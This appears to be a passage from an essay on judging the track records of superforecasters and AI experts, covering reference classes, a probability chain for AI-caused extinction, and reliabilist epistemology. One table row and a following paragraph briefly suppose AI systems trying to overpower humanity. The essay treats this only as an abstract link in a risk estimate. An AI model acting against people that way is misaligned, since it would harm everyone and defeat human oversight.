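Accuracy may have failed to predict views about the risks partly because superforecasters and domain experts disagreed about them but were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Any link between accuracy and views would therefore have had to appear within the groups. The result also depends on which questions count towards accuracy. The domain experts did better on the four AI benchmarks, and specialists also saw more danger from AI. If the institute had measured accuracy on those four questions alone, it might well have found that the more accurate people worried more.

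We can estimate how strong a link between accuracy and views on risk the tournament could have missed. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to count as statistically significant. Luck in the accuracy scores also shrinks the measured correlation, as it did for Tetlock's political experts. For this estimate, we can assume that accuracy is as stable a trait among these participants as it was in the Good Judgment Project, and that their true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with their views on risk.

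| Questions used to measure accuracy | Correlation we would expect to see | Would the tournament have detected it? |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 0.28 | Almost certainly |
| The four AI benchmarks, if independent | 0.18 | Probably |
| The four AI benchmarks, if they count as two | 0.14 | About as likely as not |

These figures are optimistic, because participants skipped some questions and probably differed less in skill than the project's volunteers. Still, the tournament is decent evidence against a strong link between general accuracy and views on risk. It does not rule out a moderate link between accuracy on AI and views on AI.

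The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a similar test using only questions about AI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that size would arise by chance 39% of the time. That figure implies that the second group's true lead is probably between −0.09 and 0.24, so any difference between the groups is small next to the differences between individuals.

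This result is weaker evidence than the several hundred respondents might suggest, because they all forecast the same five numbers in the same year. The people with earlier dates tended to expect higher benchmark scores, so they would have done better if progress in 2025 had been faster. Adding more years, rather than more respondents, would make the result less dependent on the pace of progress in 2025. The two groups were also quite alike, since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, and the survey provides little evidence about people who expect them in 2080.

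There is also a reason to expect no link between accuracy on benchmark questions and accuracy about long-range AI futures. Someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they doubt that the scores measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", whose median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. They disagree mainly about what benchmarks show. Two such people could make identical benchmark forecasts for years, so the planner could not learn which of them to believe from any number of resolved benchmark questions.

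*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that might have experiences of their own, provides a weaker test. Participants predicted how others in their field would answer two questions, and the researchers checked whether accuracy on these predictions correlated with answers to the rest of the survey. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth once digital minds exist, and this pattern held across all the questions about speed. But predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting the world, and someone could do it very well even if everyone in the field were wrong.

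### Breaking a long-range forecast into links

A planner can also divide a distant question into parts and look for a scored class near each one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and notes that much apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different stages. For the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the last stage needs splitting into a conflict and its outcome:

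P(extinction) = P(capability) × P(deployment, given capability) × P(conflict, given both) × P(extinction, given all three)

| Link | What has to happen | Nearest question type with scores | How close it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can outdo people at planning, research and persuasion | AI benchmarks; the length of task that models can complete | Fairly close |
| Deployment | People give such systems control of money, machines or weapons | AI companies' revenue; use of AI at work; the spread of earlier technologies | Partly close |
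| Conflict | AI systems, or people using them, try to overpower everyone else | Short-range questions about wars, for conflicts between people | No scored type for AI acting on its own |
| Outcome | Humanity loses, and nobody survives | None | None |

Capability has the best substitute, though that substitute keeps changing. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so the planner's evidence about 2035 will come from tests that don't exist yet. The groups in the 2022 tournament also disagreed less about this link than about some others. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) gives the median dates for a system that could pass the tournament's four tests as 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI specialists. Only nine specialists answered, and both groups' ranges stretched to about 2100 or beyond.

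Deployment is harder to forecast than capability, at least for the people who answered the AI Digest survey. Some of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and deployment. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Doubts about deployment presumably explain most of this 69-year gap, although the wording of the questions probably explains some of it.

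The geopolitics argument applies to the conflict link, because a superforecaster's record on wars is relevant to whether states would fight over AI or use it against each other. That record is much less relevant to whether an AI system would act against people on its own initiative. The AI Digest respondents did forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigns to its models' autonomy, but that level measures what a model can do, not what it would choose to do. Every link after the first is also a conditional forecast, a type on which forecasting systems have done worse than on ordinary questions. Alexander says the field's next task is to learn how the success of forecasting systems declines on less traditional types of question.

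For the outcome link, a scored class cannot exist in the usual sense, because if humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Any record of forecasts about human extinction will therefore contain only cases where it didn't happen, and whoever gave the lowest probability will always have the best score. A low estimate may be correct, but a good score on such questions is no evidence that it is. Forecasters can be scored on smaller disasters, such as pandemics with a given number of deaths, but someone would then have to argue that skill at predicting those carries over to extinction.

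An invented example shows why the missing substitutes matter. Suppose a planner assigns the four links probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a 1.1% chance of extinction. Varying the capability figure (0.8) from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the result only from 1.0% to 1.3%. Varying the outcome figure (0.2) from 0.02 to 0.5, a range that no forecaster's record could rule out, changes it from 0.1% to 2.8%. Better benchmark forecasting would therefore barely reduce the planner's uncertainty. Two advisers with equally good records on AI could also differ 25-fold on extinction without disagreeing on any scored question.

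Decomposition has risks of its own. A chain covers only one route to the outcome, so the planner has to add the chances of any others. People also tend to forget that each figure assumes the earlier links have already happened. For example, someone may call conflict with AI unlikely because they think AI will probably never be capable enough. If an earlier link already covers capability, they count the same doubt twice.

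For links with no scored class, the planner can at least check whether an adviser's answers are consistent. Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear specialists, who were the more accurate group, also came closest to adding up risk over time correctly. That is only weak evidence that consistency goes with accuracy, but the planner can do this check now. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, under the label "transformative AI". They also estimated the chance of the same growth by 2100, without the label. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Hadshar reports medians of 3.8% and 3% for superforecasters, a gap small enough to be carelessness or rounding. The AI specialists' medians were 15% and 5%, a much larger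 gap.

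## Reaching and stating a verdict on a forecaster

A planner can't always reach a verdict on a forecaster, because some questions about AI aren't similar to any type of question on which forecasters have been scored. It helps to choose the question type before looking at the scores, since otherwise a planner can usually find a type that favours the group they already preferred.

### A procedure in five steps

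1. Write down the question, its date and the decision that depends on it.
2. Before looking at any scores, list the question types that someone could reasonably use to judge the answer, and note how close each one is to the question.
3. Work out how the forecasters rank under each type.
4. Check whether the ranking holds across the list, especially among the closest types.
5. State the verdict together with its type, or withhold it if close types disagree.

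Sempere gives a good model for the first two steps. Someone deciding whether to start a company could look at the success rate of startups, of new businesses in general, of their friends' startups and of their own past projects. These four reference classes come to mind easily because the decision is clear. Sempere complains that AI questions are rarely meant to inform a decision. For example, a Metaculus tournament included a question about how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030.

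The list of types has to come before the scores because a planner who chooses afterward can pick a type on which one group leads by luck. Suppose two groups are equally good, and a planner compares them on 20 unrelated types, counting a lead as significant if luck would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one significant lead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlap between the types would change that figure, but a planner can choose from far more than 20. Dominus allowed for this effect of luck when comparing forecasters with market prices. If 90 of them were as accurate as the market, luck would make about two look significantly worse.

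The 2022 tournament's scores are already public, so a planner who has read them can't list types without knowing the results, but could ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to write the list. A better opportunity will come in 2030, when more of the questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). The planner can decide now whether that question tests forecasts of AI or forecasts of what philosophers will say, which would be much harder to decide fairly once the result is known.

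Published guidance on these steps seems thin, but several organisations follow parts of them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends registering forecasts in advance, as its staff did for 2025. Registration settles the forecasts but not the classes in which to score them. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy separately for questions built from data series and those taken from prediction markets.

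Wilson rightly withholds a verdict on the professionals and the ten best systems in FutureEval's summer 2026 season, because the sample can't confirm which group was better. The professionals led by 0.26 points, but Wilson calculates that equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The choice of team mattered much more, since a team of all 274 systems lost by 12.08 points. A verdict should therefore name the group as precisely as it names the question type.

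### Three readers and two groups

Three hypothetical readers want to know whether to trust the domain experts or the superforecasters. Nadia tests AI systems and asks what the best score on a benchmark will be next year, so that she can commission a harder test in time. Piotr manages a pension fund and asks what AI companies will earn in three years. Mei advises a government and asks how likely a global catastrophe is by 2100. Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed one in ten people worldwide, or more, in the space of five years.

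The same list of types can serve all three, but the types are not equally close to each question.

| Question type | Who did better | Benchmark score next year (Nadia) | AI revenue in three years (Piotr) | Catastrophe by 2100 (Mei) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | Domain experts | Close | Distant | Distant |
| Size and growth of the AI industry | Domain experts, slightly | Distant | Close | Distant |
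| Spread of new technology | Superforecasters, on hydrogen and carbon capture | Distant | Fairly close | Distant |
| All 38 resolved tournament questions | Neither | Distant | Distant | Distant |
| **Verdict** | | Domain experts | Domain experts, weakly | None |

The ranking is steady within Nadia's one close type, where the experts led on all four tournament benchmarks and again in the second year of Steinhardt's contest. She can say that AI experts were more reliable than superforecasters on benchmark questions one to three years ahead, in forecasts made between 2021 and 2023. She can't say how much more reliable, because the record is short and partial pooling with the general record could shrink the experts' lead to almost nothing.

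The verdict also doesn't mean she should believe the experts' number, since both groups' forecasts were too low. Adding a few points to the experts' number wouldn't reliably correct it, because the direction of the error can change. Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025, yet she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. For the end of 2026 she forecast a top score of 169 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put the record at 174, so a reader who had lowered Cotra's forecast to correct for 2025 would have been further off.

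Piotr's evidence is weaker. The experts' forecasts of spending on AI training were closer than the superforecasters', though only slightly closer on its growth, and the two groups haven't forecast revenue on enough of the same questions for him to rank them directly. The horizon is also a problem, because nobody has a scored record on AI revenue over three years. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold in 2025. It grew about 4.75-fold from the corrected starting figure, which is 1.4 times as much. Making the same error three years in a row would leave a forecast too low by a factor of about 2.7.

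He can say that AI experts have been slightly more accurate than superforecasters on the size of the AI industry, mostly over short periods, and that superforecasters were more accurate on how fast hydrogen and carbon capture would spread. How much weight he should give the experts' record on industry size depends on what he thinks limits AI revenue. If it is how good the models are, the experts' lead in forecasting benchmarks supports his verdict. If it is how quickly customers adopt the models, forecasting the spread of hydrogen and carbon capture becomes a closely related type, superforecasters rank ahead of the experts, and he has no verdict.

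For Mei, the two groups' forecasts are far apart. On extinction from any cause by 2100, an outcome even worse than a catastrophe, Karger reports an average of 6% from the experts and 1% from the superforecasters. None of the types in the table is close to her question, and those she could use instead favour different groups. Waiting would hardly help, because if extinction does not happen, the outcome favours the 1% forecast over the 6% one by only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 58 such outcomes in a row, all independent, and the question about 2100 will be resolved only once.

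Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that feedback on this subject is slow and proxies are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. That would give Mei some scores sooner, but the scores would measure a different skill from predicting the world, as in the survey on digital minds.

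She may not need a verdict. A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk if the superforecasters are right and 0.6 if the experts are. If the measure is worth its cost for a 0.1-point reduction, she should adopt it whichever group she believes, and if it isn't worth its cost even for a 0.6-point reduction, she should reject it. Her choice of group matters only for measures in between. For those, she should say that she is relying on arguments about AI, because the track records don't show which group to believe.

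### How verdicts go wrong

A new boundary that just excludes a bad result is a sign that someone has narrowed the class of questions in response to a failure. Early in 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on ForecastBench's market questions. By July, a system had ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions. Good Judgment then objected that some of them, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were really data questions "in market clothing".

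Good Judgment turned instead to interest rates. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than a market price of 92% would have earned. Good Judgment had criticised the benchmark's data-heavy questions and its human scores from 2024 before the loss, so those objections were not excuses made afterwards, though its objection to the market questions looks more like one.

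AI specialists can also discount a bad result after seeing it. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth of 413 in the 2025 survey and did worst on SWE-Bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. A defender could decide afterwards that software problems are a poor test of AI forecasting. The AI Futures Project avoided this by reporting the miss along with the rank.

People sometimes give a forecast more authority by extending a verdict on the forecaster beyond the questions it was based on. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on course for 2030. The word "naively" is needed because respondents with later dates scored about as well. Admirers of superforecasters make the same inference when they cite tournaments about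 elections and bond yields to support a low estimate of the probability of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans something similar but more careful. After experts underestimated scores on a hard programming benchmark, the institute said it wanted to find the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. That is worth studying, but readers would be wrong to treat those beliefs as proven because the forecasters were right about programming.

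If questions that resolved badly have been dropped from a forecaster's record, a reader can often catch this by comparing the number of questions asked with the number scored. This is harder when the record is informal. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that newcomers to the AI risk community tend to know about Yudkowsky's contributions but not the negative parts of his track record, and defer to him more than they should. Good Judgment's interest rate examples are also successes, and a reader can learn little from them without the failures from the same period.

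Even a complete list of a forecaster's predictions can be graded generously. The *State of AI Report* publishes a justification for every grade it gives itself. Its hit rate for predictions from 2018 to 2024 is 53% if partial hits count as misses and 59% if they count as half. For its ten predictions in 2025, which had two hits and five partial hits, the rate is 20% or 45%. Some omissions from a list are legitimate, such as the AI Digest survey's question about persuasion, which lapsed for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecast.

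Epoch AI observes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Forecasts of them may then be right or wrong together, so what look like several successes may have a single cause. If a forecaster's errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them gives about as much information as averaging the errors on *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. For five questions and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5/3.4, or about one and a half.

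The experts' four wins on benchmarks in 2022 are open to this objection. So is a superforecaster's long record of predicting little change, if the questions all come from the same few calm years. The objection holds for either record if one different event, such as a pause in AI progress or a war, would have reversed most of the results.

A verdict can wrongly rely on a record made by a method the forecaster has abandoned, and checking the dates usually reveals this. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected a system that could pass four tests of general ability later than the AI specialists did. By the spring of 2026, the order had reversed on a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said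 2050. The definitions differ and so do many of the people, but a critic who dismisses superforecasters today because they always expect slow progress is relying on their forecasts from 2022.

AI researchers can also get credit today for their past forecasts. Their 2016 forecasts of what AI would do by 2022 were about right overall, but those forecasts came before large language models existed, and most of the researchers presumably reason about AI quite differently now. A planner should ask what has changed, as with Christiano's error bars, before counting an old record for or against anyone.

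### Whether a verdict can depend on the purpose

Nadia and Mei can look at the same experts and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Some philosophers would say that reliabilism always allowed this, because a process has a success rate only as a member of some type. Others object that whether a belief is justified shouldn't depend on who is asking.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* (McKenna 2015) defends a version of the first view. On this view, the relevant type is the one that best explains why the person holds the belief, and which explanation is best depends on what the evaluator needs it for. If an impatient driver crashes at a busy roundabout where many others have crashed, the best explanation for a jury deciding who was responsible is the driver's recklessness. For an official who wants to improve the city's transport, it is the traffic.

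McKenna holds that the relevant type is objectively the one people should consider given their purpose, whether or not they do. This is meant to repair Heller's context rule, which seems to let people choose the type even when they are wrong about how someone formed the belief, as Jones was about Smith and the bird. A jury that never hears about the recklessness has missed the best explanation, whatever its members think. Likewise, if slow adoption is what limits AI revenue, Piotr ought to count hydrogen and carbon capture even if he has never thought of them.

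This leaves much to judgement. McKenna offers no general rule for getting from a purpose to a type, and denies that reliabilists need one. Conee and Feldman would say this leaves the generality problem unsolved. The five steps don't supply such a rule either, and only require the planner to choose a type early and in writing, which makes a self-serving choice easier to spot.

The opposing view is strongest when applied to a single belief. Take a superforecaster who believed in October 2022 that no AI would win gold at the Olympiad by July 2025. Laboratory managers could call her belief unjustified while a foreign ministry calls it justified, even though her evidence and reasoning are the same. An answer that depends on who is judging doesn't help her decide whether she ought to hold the belief.

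Several reliabilists therefore try to identify the relevant type of process from the believer's situation. Miracchi holds that the type depends on how the person formed her confidence. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem*, a doctoral dissertation, criticises attempts to determine the type by the believer's own practical interests, and argues that it must depend on what could have happened as well as on what caused the belief. An outsider's interests seem even less promising, since they are unconnected to how the belief was formed.

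Separating two claims resolves much of the dispute over how to judge forecasters. "The experts did better than the superforecasters on these benchmark questions" is true or false for everyone, while "Benchmark questions are the ones to use" is true for Nadia and false for Mei. Nadia's verdict combines the two, and it is reliabilist because success rates alone determine the ranking. The verdict isn't about whether any particular forecast was justified, so it doesn't make justification depend on her interests. McKenna's view does, which is a drawback for anyone who wanted reliabilism to give one answer for each belief.

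McKenna thinks purposes might also help with the threshold problem, the question of how reliable a process has to be before the beliefs it produces count as justified. That seems more plausible for decisions than for justification. Nadia loses little if she commissions a test a few months early, so a small and uncertain lead is enough for her. A government that meant to close AI laboratories relying on the same experts could reasonably require a much larger and more certain lead.
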